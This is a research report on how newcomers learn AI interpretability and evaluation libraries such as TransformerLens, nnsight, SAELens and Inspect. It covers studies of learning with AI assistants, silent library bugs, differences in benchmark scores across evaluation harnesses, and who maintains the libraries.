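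Outside the cohorts, a newcomer named Declan, a former iOS engineer, writes in *Fit testing AI benchmarking* that he got an eval of moral reasoning accepted within three weeks. He found the work close to his old job, and it was his first project with Claude Code. His experience, the coding agent and Inspect may all have helped. He also thought that creating an eval was probably one of the easier tasks in the field. In the cohorts, too, the original paper already specifies what to test.

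Reviewing the code also takes time. Arcadia Impact estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time, apparently per week, to answer contributors and fix bugs promptly in more than 80% of cases, but it expected to have fewer than 45. Generality Labs now maintains the project and, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, accepts code only from contributors it has already approved. Others can report faults or list an eval that they host themselves.

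### A study that would isolate the tools

Separating the effect of a library from that of a course would require teaching the same material without the library, which none of these programmes does. A randomised study, like those researchers have run on other programmers, could assign half of a class to TransformerLens and half to plain PyTorch hooks. Everyone would get the same lectures, teachers and AI coding agent. In a version for Inspect, the comparison group would write its own evaluation code.

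After the course, each participant would get a research question without a set answer, such as where an unfamiliar model stores a certain kind of fact. The organisers would record the time to the first sound result and the minutes of help from mentors. Coding tests would be a poor substitute. MATS (2026) found in three cohorts that scores on a coding test predicted who got into its research fellowship but not how mentors rated their work there. This may be partly because MATS had already turned away most of the low scorers. Mentors' scores for separate qualities also mostly reflected one overall impression, so judges in the study should see only the results, without knowing who produced them or with which tool.

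A follow-up with the same people could test whether skills carry over. Half of each group would join a project that uses TransformerLens, and half would join one that uses nnsight. If knowledge of a particular library matters, the people trained on TransformerLens should have their biggest lead on the TransformerLens project. If their lead is the same on both, they carried over a more general understanding of how to run such experiments.

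With the same statistical standards as in the earlier calculation for new hires, the smallest time saving that the study could reliably detect is about

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the completion times and n is the number of people in each group. Suppose σ is four working days. One ARENA course, split into two groups of 13, could detect only a saving of 4.4 days or more. TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026, according to Kyriacos (2026), in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*. A class of that size could detect a saving of about 2.6 days. Both courses have participants program in pairs, so the organisers would have to keep each pair within one group, or the comparison group would pick up the library from their partners.

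## Experiments on learning unfamiliar code, with and without AI help

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing newcomers who use TransformerLens or nnsight with newcomers who do the same work without either library. The closest evidence comes from a study of a tool for teaching interpretability and from research on how programmers learn unfamiliar languages, projects and libraries.

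### Interpretability for beginners

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool that lets people patch activations without writing code. The tool runs large open-weight models through NDIF, the remote service behind nnsight. Its grid uses the logit lens to show which words the activation at each layer and position is closest to, and users patch by dragging one cell onto another.

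In a test with 61 people who had no expertise in the field, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive page that teaches how a transformer is built. This was a demanding comparison, since *Transformer Explainer* (2024) reports a 90-person study in which the page's users scored higher on a quiz than people who read a blog post or watched a video.

The knowledge test at the end was inconclusive. It showed neither that PatchLens users learned more nor that the two groups learned equally well. The clearest difference was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 others. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding, and the easier tool led them to try more experiments.

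An earlier workshop by the same group suggests that beginners get stuck when they try to generalize from their first results. Thirteen philosophy graduate students worked through a Python notebook that applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B on NDIF. Ten finished, and nine of those found behaviour that looked interesting. One student's prompt paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, then gave "pilot". Several of the model's middle layers ranked "steward" highly, while the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student didn't know how to get from one prompt to a conclusion about the model in general.

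The Python code slowed the students down, but Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the main barrier was designing experiments. The workshop had no comparison group, and few alignment recruits would be philosophers who had never programmed a model. Programmers would presumably have less trouble with the code but about as much trouble designing experiments.

### Moving from one tool to another

Skills carry over between teams only if knowing one tool helps with the next, but sometimes it makes the next one harder to learn. In *Here We Go Again*, Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020) read 450 Stack Overflow posts in which someone related one programming language to another. In 276 of them (61%), the person had carried over an assumption that was false in the other language.

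Programmers made false assumptions even when switching between similar languages. Kotlin is closely related to Java, yet 24 of the 30 posts about that pair contained a false assumption, compared with 14 of 30 for Java and C#. These rates don't show that experience hurts more often than it helps, because people seldom post about switching languages when it goes smoothly.

In one of the posts, a programmer who knew R wanted to change selected values in a table using Pandas, a Python library for data. In R, a single expression selects the values and changes them. The programmer's Python version was

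```python
data['y'][data['x'] > value] = 1
```

Here the first pair of brackets returned a copy, so the command didn't change the original table as the programmer expected.

Shrestha and colleagues also interviewed 16 professional programmers who had recently changed languages. Most had learned without formal training, and all looked things up only as they needed them. One, with 15 years of experience, kept typing R's `a[1]` for the first item in a Python list instead of `a[0]`, and would then lose five minutes working out why nothing made sense.

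The alignment libraries are more alike than most programming languages, since all of them are Python packages. Some mistakes people make when switching between them are easy to notice, such as breaking nnsight's rule about the order of layers. Others produce no error, such as running old TransformerLens analysis code on the unprocessed weights that TransformerBridge uses by default.

Prior knowledge can also help. Shrestha and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and Anderson in which writing a solution in one language made it easier to learn another. Teaching can encourage this kind of transfer. *It's Like Python But* (2018) describes Transfer Tutor, a program that shows code in a familiar language beside code in a new one, points out what carries over and warns about likely misconceptions. Programmers who used it to learn R from Python found the comparisons useful. A similar guide for TransformerLens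 users learning nnsight could be short, and it should begin with the mistakes that produce no error message.

### Joining an existing project

Newcomers to a team also have to find their way around its code. In *Overcoming Open Source Project Entry Barriers with a Portal for Newcomers* (2016), Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues tested whether better-organised information makes this easier. They had already catalogued 58 barriers that newcomers to open-source projects face. They then built FLOSScoach, a website that put a project's instructions, required skills, easy tasks and contacts in one place.

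In the experiment, 65 students at two Brazilian universities had a month to contribute code to an open-source project, such as the office software LibreOffice. Thirty-one had access to FLOSScoach and 34 did not, and all kept diaries.

The website helped students get started. In 12 of the 19 diaries analysed from students without it, the writers were unsure how to begin, while nobody who used it reported feeling lost. But students in both groups still struggled to set up the software, understand the code and find the part they had to change. These technical problems were the main reason most of them failed to deliver a contribution in time.

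Confidence rose in 17 of the 24 students who used the website and fell in 12 of the 19 who didn't. This is a reason to be cautious about confidence ratings such as ARENA's, because better orientation can raise them while the technical problems remain. The remaining students in the two groups may not have been comparable, because Steinmacher and colleagues excluded those who wrote too few diary entries or skipped the final questionnaire, which removed more of the group without the website.

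FLOSScoach organised information but included no new technical tools. nnsight's remote models and Inspect's ready-made sandboxes handle some of the setup that the students couldn't complete, so they may help where documentation alone did not. They won't help a recruit find the right file in a team's own code.

### Learning a library with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the experiment most like a newcomer's first day with a shared library. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the assistant could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

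The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). That group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI (p = 0.01), according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think that these programmers learned by fixing their errors.

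The averages don't show the large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to check and fix code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
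| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with.

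In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, because several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python. Shen and Tamkin added hints about Python to the main study, and there the AI group was no longer clearly faster. An AI assistant may therefore save recruits with weak Python a lot of time that a library like TransformerLens can't.

An hour with Trio is a poor model of several weeks on a research team, and GPT-4o is far less capable than current coding agents, which can edit files, run the code and correct it themselves. An agent would probably save much more time on tasks like these. Shen and Tamkin expect that people using one would also understand even less, because they would have less to do.

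Other trials suggest that the loss is avoidable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and the people who gained had mostly used the assistant to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants chose how to use the AI in these trials too, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference. Still, telling recruits to ask for explanations takes almost no effort.

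### Measuring the time AI saves

Results on how much AI speeds up programmers go out of date quickly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes an early-2025 experiment in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or banned on each. The developers were working on projects they had known for five years on average. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

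Newer AI tools have since overtaken the ones used in that trial. METR, which ran the trial, started a larger one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

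METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of them held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most.

More recent figures are higher but come from weaker methods. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated in July that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

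None of this measures people new to the project. The most useful finding from the 2025 trial may be that people judged their own speed badly, because ARENA participants' estimates of the time they saved depend on the same kind of judgment.

### When an agent writes the experiment

If an agent can write the code for an experiment, having to learn a library may no longer hold newcomers back much. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) remarked in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that getting started on interpretability research is often a matter of "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". The post appeared in April on the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside models. Chanin helps maintain the SAELens library, so he has no obvious reason to play down the value of libraries.

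Their post gives the example of Zach Goldfine, who was still learning from ARENA's curriculum when he built a harness that guides coding agents through replicating interpretability papers on other models. The user gives Claude Code or Codex a short request that names a paper and a model. The agent is supposed to run the experiments, on a laptop if the model is small, and submit the results to a shared collection. Goldfine used the harness for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. The replication covers six open-weight models with one to nine billion parameters.

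This is a lot for a learner to attempt, and a few years ago much of the work would have gone into hooks and adapters. It is less clear whether the results are sound enough for a team to build on. Lin and colleagues still hoped to see, among other things, a comparison with replications done by hand.

AI agents could greatly reduce the benefit of a shared library. In the earlier example of ten newcomers, learning the tools takes four of the twelve weeks of ramp-up. Suppose an agent cuts those four weeks to one without a shared library.

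| Help available | Ramp-up (weeks) | Net gain by week 12 (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent nor library | 12 | −30 |
| Agent only | 9 | 7.5 |
| Agent and a perfect library | 8 | 20 |

The library still adds 12.5 person-weeks, but without agents it would have added 50. The agent alone is now enough to make recruiting worthwhile.

Agents often work through libraries, though this calculation treats the two as substitutes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component of a known circuit does. The agent chose the prompts and positions, then called ready-made functions, built with TransformerLens, for patching, the logit lens, attention patterns and finding tokens, rather than writing its own hooks. It made 6,382 calls, about 14 for each component it studied.

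Stable, documented functions help an agent for much the same reasons they help a person. If a patching function contains a mistake, someone can fix it once for every experiment. Dumas tests nnterp's common interface so that researchers can use the same intervention code on more than 50 model variants. An agent could write separate hooks for each one, but somebody would have more code to check. Sudden changes also cause trouble, because an agent that knows nnsight from older examples may use outdated names until it reads the current documentation.

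How much these advantages matter is unknown, because Haklay and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one that wrote its own hooks. As agents improve, they may need libraries less for writing code, but the people who review their work would still benefit from short programs with familiar names.

### Recognising a wrong result

A newcomer with an agent also has to know when to distrust it. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations with those in six published analyses, and the agent seemed to do well. But Claude, the agent's underlying model, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. It also did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and could not run experiments. Matching a published analysis was therefore weak evidence that the agent had discovered anything by experiment.

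Disagreement between the agent and published work was also hard to interpret. A published analysis had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A newcomer who assumed the published analysis was correct would have concluded that the agent was wrong.

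Good records make such problems easier to find. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) argues that an agent's final message is not enough to show that a replication succeeded. Its workflow has the agent save evidence for each result it tries to reproduce, and checks that evidence before counting the work as complete. A mentor can then inspect the evidence without repeating the experiment, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment answers the question.

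In Shen and Tamkin's results, the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind the others at finding bugs. Newcomers who rely on agents from the first day may therefore produce experiments quickly but check them poorly, which would leave mentors to do the checking.

A trial could measure this directly by giving newcomers a set of agent-written experiments, some with planted mistakes such as a patch at the wrong token or an SAE used at the wrong layer, and counting how many mistakes they caught. Half the newcomers would see code written with TransformerLens and half would see plain PyTorch hooks. Both groups could use AI, which would avoid a problem in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, where 25 to 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

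## Comparisons across tools: fragmentation and wrong results

Repeating an experiment with different software can catch mistakes. If two libraries run the same model on the same text and save the activation at the same place, they should produce the same numbers, apart from rounding. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, checked this because the study's 12 models needed two tools. Jeong used TransformerLens for eight models and hand-written Hugging Face hooks for the four that Jeong reports TransformerLens didn't support.

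Llama 3.2 3B worked in both tools, so Jeong used each one to extract a vector for each of 21 emotion categories, such as "calm" and "hostile". The lowest cosine similarity between the two tools' vectors for the same category was 0.999997, where 1 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

TransformerLens and Hugging Face number layer outputs differently. The output of layer 11 in TransformerLens is item 12 in Hugging Face's list of hidden states, because item 0 is the input to the first layer. A newcomer who used 11 in both would compare the outputs of neighbouring layers and might mistake the mismatch for a small numerical difference.

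Jeong's other choices mattered far more than the library. When Jeong repeated an earlier experiment with 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers and kept the other settings the same, the pattern of similarities between emotions correlated with the earlier pattern at only 0.53 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 in Mistral 7B.

The check on the tools covered one model and tested only reading activations, not changing them. Jeong had written the intervention code only in TransformerLens, so the study reports the effects of interventions for only eight of the twelve models.

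Reproductions of published studies agree less closely. Bayat Makou and colleagues used Murano to repeat a study of how Llama 2 13B represents truth. Adding a "truth direction" to the activations for false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements, compared with 85% in the original. But when they trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones, accuracy differed from the original by up to 10.5 percentage points. The comparison can't show how much of that difference came from the software.

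### Why new tools keep appearing

The four shared libraries have many alternatives, and some of these run on top of them.

| Tool | Main use | Relation to the four libraries |
|---|---|---|
| pyvene | Interventions that the user describes in a standard form | Alternative to TransformerLens and nnsight |
| Interpreto | Explaining outputs by input words or by learned concepts | Uses nnsight |
| Murano | Building whole experiments from ready-made steps | Uses nnsight and SAELens |
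| CircuitKIT | Finding circuits, testing them and using them to edit models | Uses TransformerLens |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Running benchmarks in a standard way to reproduce published results | Alternative to Inspect |
| HELM | Testing models on a broad set of scenarios and metrics | Alternative to Inspect |

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the difference between the last two in much these terms.

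New tools keep appearing partly because researchers want things that conflict. TransformerLens offered uniform names across models and nnsight preserved exact model behaviour, until nnterp combined the two. Speed also conflicts with access, because faster versions of the attention step, such as FlashAttention, don't make the attention weights available. To read those weights through nnterp, a researcher has to switch the model to a slower version.

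Other developers want one package to cover more of the work. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) point out in *INTERPRETO* that researchers often need separate packages to collect activations, learn features from them and label the features. Interpreto puts all these steps behind one interface, with 15 ways to learn concepts and seven measures of concept quality.

Circuit research has a similar problem. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) explains that each paper tends to come with its own code and file format. The code also builds in choices that affect the results. To test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers disable the rest of the model by setting its activations to zero or replacing them with averages or values from another input. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work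 in which this choice alone could reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

CircuitKIT offers 13 such methods in one library. Its developers have tried six of them on four model families, but the other seven only on GPT-2, with the Mary-and-John task. CircuitKIT also depends on version 2 of TransformerLens, so until it is updated, its users can't study models that only version 3 supports.

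This fragmentation slows newcomers less than it might seem from the number of tools, because someone who knows nnsight already understands much of what Murano and Interpreto do underneath. But a fault in nnsight can also affect the tools built on it.

### A wrong result without an error message

The silent bugs Dumas reports from version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library came from researchers' common habit of writing `output[0]` to take a layer's activation out of its tuple. Llama and Qwen layers now return the activation directly as a tensor, PyTorch's term for an array of numbers, but `output[0]` still runs without an error.

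Suppose a researcher runs two prompts of three tokens each through a model that represents each token with two numbers, and wants the activation at the last token of each prompt.

```python
import torch

h = torch.tensor([[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6]],
                  [[7, 8], [9, 10], [11, 12]]])

old_output = (h,)
new_output = h

print(old_output[0][:, -1])   # [[5, 6], [11, 12]]
print(new_output[0][:, -1])   # [2, 4, 6]
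```

The old output gives the right answer. With the new output, `[0]` selects the first prompt, and `[:, -1]` then takes the second number from each of its tokens. Both expressions are valid, so Python raises no error.

Later code may still fail, for example if it tries to multiply these three numbers by weights that expect two. Other code keeps running. Suppose a researcher steers a model by adding a vector `v` to its activations:

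```python
output[0][:] += v
```

This changes every token in every prompt with the old output, but only those in the first prompt with the new one. If steering normally changes the model's answer to 80% of prompts, a researcher who runs 32 together should see about 26 changed answers but will now see at most one. They could easily conclude that steering doesn't work on this model. Testing with a single prompt would not reveal the problem, because both versions do the same thing in that case.

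Experience with PyTorch helps people find such a fault, but only once somebody suspects one. AI coding agents may also repeat the fault, since many of the older notebooks they learned from contain `output[0]`.

### Checks against the original model

nnterp runs a set of tests whenever it loads a model. They check that each part returns an activation of the expected shape, that attention weights add up to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality, meaning roughly that a change affects only later computations. According to Dumas, the tests caught the version 4.54 change on the first day. nnterp's users were then safe as long as they used its `layers_output`, which handles both forms.

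Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. The faulty steering code above would pass a test that only checked whether an intervention changes the output, because the first prompt's answer does change. A shape test catches the bug because it compares the activation's shape with the library's expected shape.

TransformerLens has a more thorough comparison, which somebody has to run separately. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*, the benchmark compares TransformerBridge first with the original Hugging Face model and then with the older HookedTransformer, once with unprocessed weights and once with the folding and centring that many older analyses assume. It also has the model write text and uses GPT-2 to score its readability. For some architectures, the benchmark skips the comparison with HookedTransformer because their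 hooks return activations of different shapes.

Another test compares individual parts, such as an attention step or MLP. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* sets both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 0.0001. Under PyTorch's usual rule, two values a and b match if

|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |b|

If the original value is 2, the other value may differ by up to 0.0003. This tolerance allows for rounding but should catch most real differences between two implementations.

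A match shows that the library computes what the original model does, but the user may still have chosen the wrong one of two similar hooks.

### One benchmark, several scores

Results can differ more between evaluation tools, because a benchmark's questions and answers leave many settings open. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, measured 55% accuracy (±3 points) for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI blamed different evaluation settings but couldn't find out which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

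Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* later compared how four libraries run GPQA Diamond. Their prompts differed, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 in lm-evaluation-harness to 1 in OpenAI's code for its gpt-oss models. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so these differences could have been due to chance.

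The framework that loads a model and generates its answers can also affect the score. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on six benchmarks in five frameworks. They turned off random sampling, so each model always chose its most likely next token. The table gives the average difference from plain Hugging Face code over 14 measures, in points out of 100.

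| Model | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The fifth framework, Hugging Face's own pipeline, gave the same scores as the plain code. LangChain also used the same copy of the model, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute its differences to how it prepares prompts. They attribute vLLM's differences to rounding in its own version of the computation. Ollama converts the model to another file format and splits text into tokens with its own code, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two. The effects may differ in larger models.

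How a framework determines a model's answer to a multiple-choice question can matter far more. It can let the model write a reply and look for the chosen letter, as Inspect's built-in solver does, or it can calculate which option has the highest probability under the model. The second method is the default in widely used evaluation code, including lm-evaluation-harness. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,679 questions with 26 combinations of scoring method, prompt format and answer order. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, and scoring method had the largest effect overall.

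Parupudi considers all 26 combinations equally defensible, which is debatable because developers train chat models to write replies, and the likelihood method may underrate them. The top model also changed less often than the range of scores suggests. One of two models came first in 24 of the 26 combinations, and two others came first once each, by one and three questions. Even so, a newcomer who moves a multiple-choice test from Inspect to lm-evaluation-harness could get a very different score on the same questions.

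Agents' test results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. In safety work, such a difference could decide whether a model appears to have a dangerous skill. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that similar changes altered the scores and ranking of ten models.

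### Checking a copied benchmark

The 5% tolerance in Inspect Evals should catch such differences between a new implementation and the published result. Abbas and colleagues write that contributors should test on the whole dataset if they can, but often test on only 10 to 20% of it or limit their spending to $100.

Small samples make the check unreliable. Suppose the published accuracy is 70%, the new implementation is a perfect copy, and a contributor tests it on 40 random questions. If the tolerance means five percentage points, the copy will pass only when the model gets 26 to 30 answers right, so it will fail about four times in ten. A faulty copy that lowers accuracy by three points will often pass.

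The check also needs a reliable reference. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined one fixed version of Inspect Evals to see whether the evidence behind published results was still available. The original records were enough to reconstruct a published claim, such as that one model beat another, for 14 of the 124 eligible evals.

The 110 evals and their published results may still be sound. Many of the evals run well, but a new run produces new answers and can't recover the ones behind an old claim. Qin and Tong reviewed 103 of the 110 in the main part of their census. In 47 cases they couldn't tie the available evidence firmly to the claim, in 35 they lacked the results needed to compare models, and in nine they lacked the grading model's decisions. The other 12 had various problems, such as an unclear definition of what the eval measured.

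Complete records can still support more than one conclusion. Qin and Tong also studied AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that was not among the 124. By the published method, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 20.8% of cases and against GPT-4o-mini in 27.2%. Another documented method, which takes into account whether the agent did its real task, gives 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini, reversing their order. Claude 3.5 was the safest by both methods. Qin and Tong class the second method as disputed, but a team could choose it in good faith.

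Inspect's logs can preserve most of this evidence if teams publish them. Without the logs, a newcomer who gets a different score may spend days looking for a bug when the cause is an unreported setting.

### One standard or several

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that independent organisations should run the tests that companies report, using one published method. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI reported results on 477 of them, while Anthropic moved from 489 to the full set and changed how many attempts it averaged, from 5 to 25 and back. People still compared the scores as if they came from the same test. Under the essay's proposal, the standard could change over time, as European car crash tests do, provided the testers mark old and new results as incomparable. Companies could also report a result from their own tools next to the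 standard one.

Reporting both results makes sense because they measure different things. Epoch AI recommends a common scaffold for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out how much a model can do. For safety, how much a model can do is often more important than how it compares with others, and a standard scaffold could hide this if it suits the model poorly.

Abbas and colleagues, who maintained Inspect Evals, warn that a central collection could spread its own errors through the field and neglect abilities that nobody has added a test for. Shared errors are also hard to notice. Suppose any library has a 5% chance of containing a fault that spoils a particular result. If two teams use the same library, there is a 5% chance that both get the wrong answer, and their agreement makes it look right. If they use unrelated libraries, the chance that both are wrong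 is 0.05², or 0.25%, and there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one is wrong, in which case the teams disagree and have a reason to investigate.

A popular library should have fewer faults, because more people use it and report problems. If two teams shared a library and this lowered the chance of a fault from 5% to 1%, each team would get far fewer wrong results. But the chance that both teams are wrong would be 1%, four times the 0.25% chance with two unrelated libraries.

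Few interpretability libraries are independent of each other. Murano and Interpreto both rely on nnsight, so a result that agrees in both has not been checked independently of nnsight. The version 4.54 change to Hugging Face's layers could affect anyone who used them, through nnsight or through their own hooks. TransformerLens 2 ran its own code for each model, so it should not have been affected. Version 3 gained support for thousands of models by giving up that independence, which makes the old HookedTransformer more useful as a check than its age suggests.

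These risks don't outweigh the benefits of a common library for quick onboarding. A team can teach every newcomer the same library and repeat only its most important results in a second tool that shares as little code as possible with the first. Repeating a result would also be a good early task for a newcomer, because the mentor already knows roughly what the answer should be and can focus on any difference from it.

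## Maintenance records: who keeps the libraries working

Maintainers have to update the libraries when Hugging Face changes what a layer returns or a company releases a model with an unusual structure. They also review contributions, fix faults and publish releases. Newcomers rely on them for working software and often for answers to questions. The libraries' release notes, funding requests and contribution rules give a good idea of how few people do this work, but contain little information about how fast anyone learns.

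### TransformerLens changes hands

At the end of March 2024, Joseph Bloom of SAELens asked Bryce Meyer to become the primary maintainer of TransformerLens, the library Neel Nanda had created. Meyer started part-time a few days later. Many pull requests (proposed code changes that a maintainer must review before accepting) had gone unanswered for a long time. Meyer wrote that he and the contributors had dealt with all of them in about a month and merged around 30, though many reported problems remained. piwheels' *transformer-lens*, a list of the library's versions, includes at least 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025.

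Jonah Larson had worked with Meyer before and heard about TransformerLens from him. Larson followed the work on version 3.0 from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn, and became primary maintainer in February 2026 because Meyer needed to step back. Meyer still helped him finish the release.

Meyer and Larson are both software engineers with at least ten years' experience, and neither came from alignment research. In an emergency, a library could therefore probably recruit maintainers from the wider software industry without taking researchers off their projects. Meyer cleared a queue within a month of starting, but Larson had followed the redesign for months before he took charge of it. Both came to the project through someone they knew, which is an unreliable way to replace the main person behind a library that much of the field learns on.

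They inherited the same complaint, that TransformerLens didn't support the models users wanted to study. Meyer predicted in 2024 that this problem would "grow exponentially" as companies released more models. He proposed three solutions: a general wrapper around Hugging Face's models, plug-ins that outsiders could publish, and settings that different models could share. He thought it very likely that none of them would work. Version 3.0 uses a wrapper, but it took more than a year, and requests for specific models kept growing in the meantime.

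Each new architecture still needs an adapter. Larson wants to document how to write adapters clearly enough that contributors don't need to know the library's internals. He is also building a tool that would have Claude draft an adapter, starting from the model's architecture name on Hugging Face, and he hopes eventually to automate the whole job.

Writing an adapter is a good task for an AI because the result can be checked against the original model. Both should give the same outputs, and every new adapter has to go through tests that compare them. But matching outputs don't prove that every hook has the right name, so someone has to check the names as well. If an adapter attached the name for the attention step's output to the activation after it, the model would still answer correctly, but a researcher would patch the wrong place. According to TransformerLens, its main benchmark also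 doesn't cover Mamba models, which process text differently from transformers. Separate tests cover them, and the maintainers plan to extend the benchmark only if such models become a priority or a user asks.

### The cost of old names

TransformerLens's maintainers also have to keep older research code running. The input to the first layer used to be `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. Old notebooks still work because an alias layer translates old names into new ones. Larson writes that aliases have "a real maintenance cost", since the code, tests and documentation all have to allow for two names. This may be one reason the instructions conflict about when the old hook names work. The documentation is also inconsistent about model names. The migration guide has instructions to replace the short name `gpt2` with `openai-community/gpt2`, but the first example in the README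 still uses `gpt2`.

The short model names will disappear in the next major version, and Larson is considering removing the alias layer at the same time. Removing it would save the maintainers work but break many of the notebooks and tutorials newcomers learn from, unless their authors updated them. Larson also intends to remove HookedTransformer, the library's own implementation of each model. Researchers who want to check a result against independent code would then have to keep an old version installed.

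When Meyer took over, he adopted semantic versioning, so the first part of the version number now goes up to warn users when an update removes something their code might rely on. Before that, updates renamed things without changing the first number, so a project written for TransformerLens 1.0 could break on version 1.17.

### The SAELens rewrite

SAELens went from version 5 to version 6 on 14 July 2025, eleven weeks after the first trial release, according to its release list. The maintainers wanted to simplify the library and make it easier to add new kinds of SAE. They also separated SAE training from the code for language models, so that people could train SAEs on other kinds of model, such as vision models.

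For people who only load existing SAEs, the main change is one line:

```python
# version 5
sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id)

# version 6
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id)
```

The old line should still work, with a warning. People who train SAEs have more to change, because version 6 restructured the settings and removed many options. For example, users could once set the number of features with an expansion factor, so a factor of 16 with activations of 1,024 numbers gave 16,384 features. Version 6 accepts only the number itself, as `d_sae=16384`.

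SAELens' maintainers wrote in the migration guide that having so many options had been "both confusing and daunting to new users". The rewrite made experienced users change their code, partly so that newcomers would have less to learn. That trade is reasonable if many more people are about to arrive, but harder to justify in an emergency, when experienced users have no time to spare.

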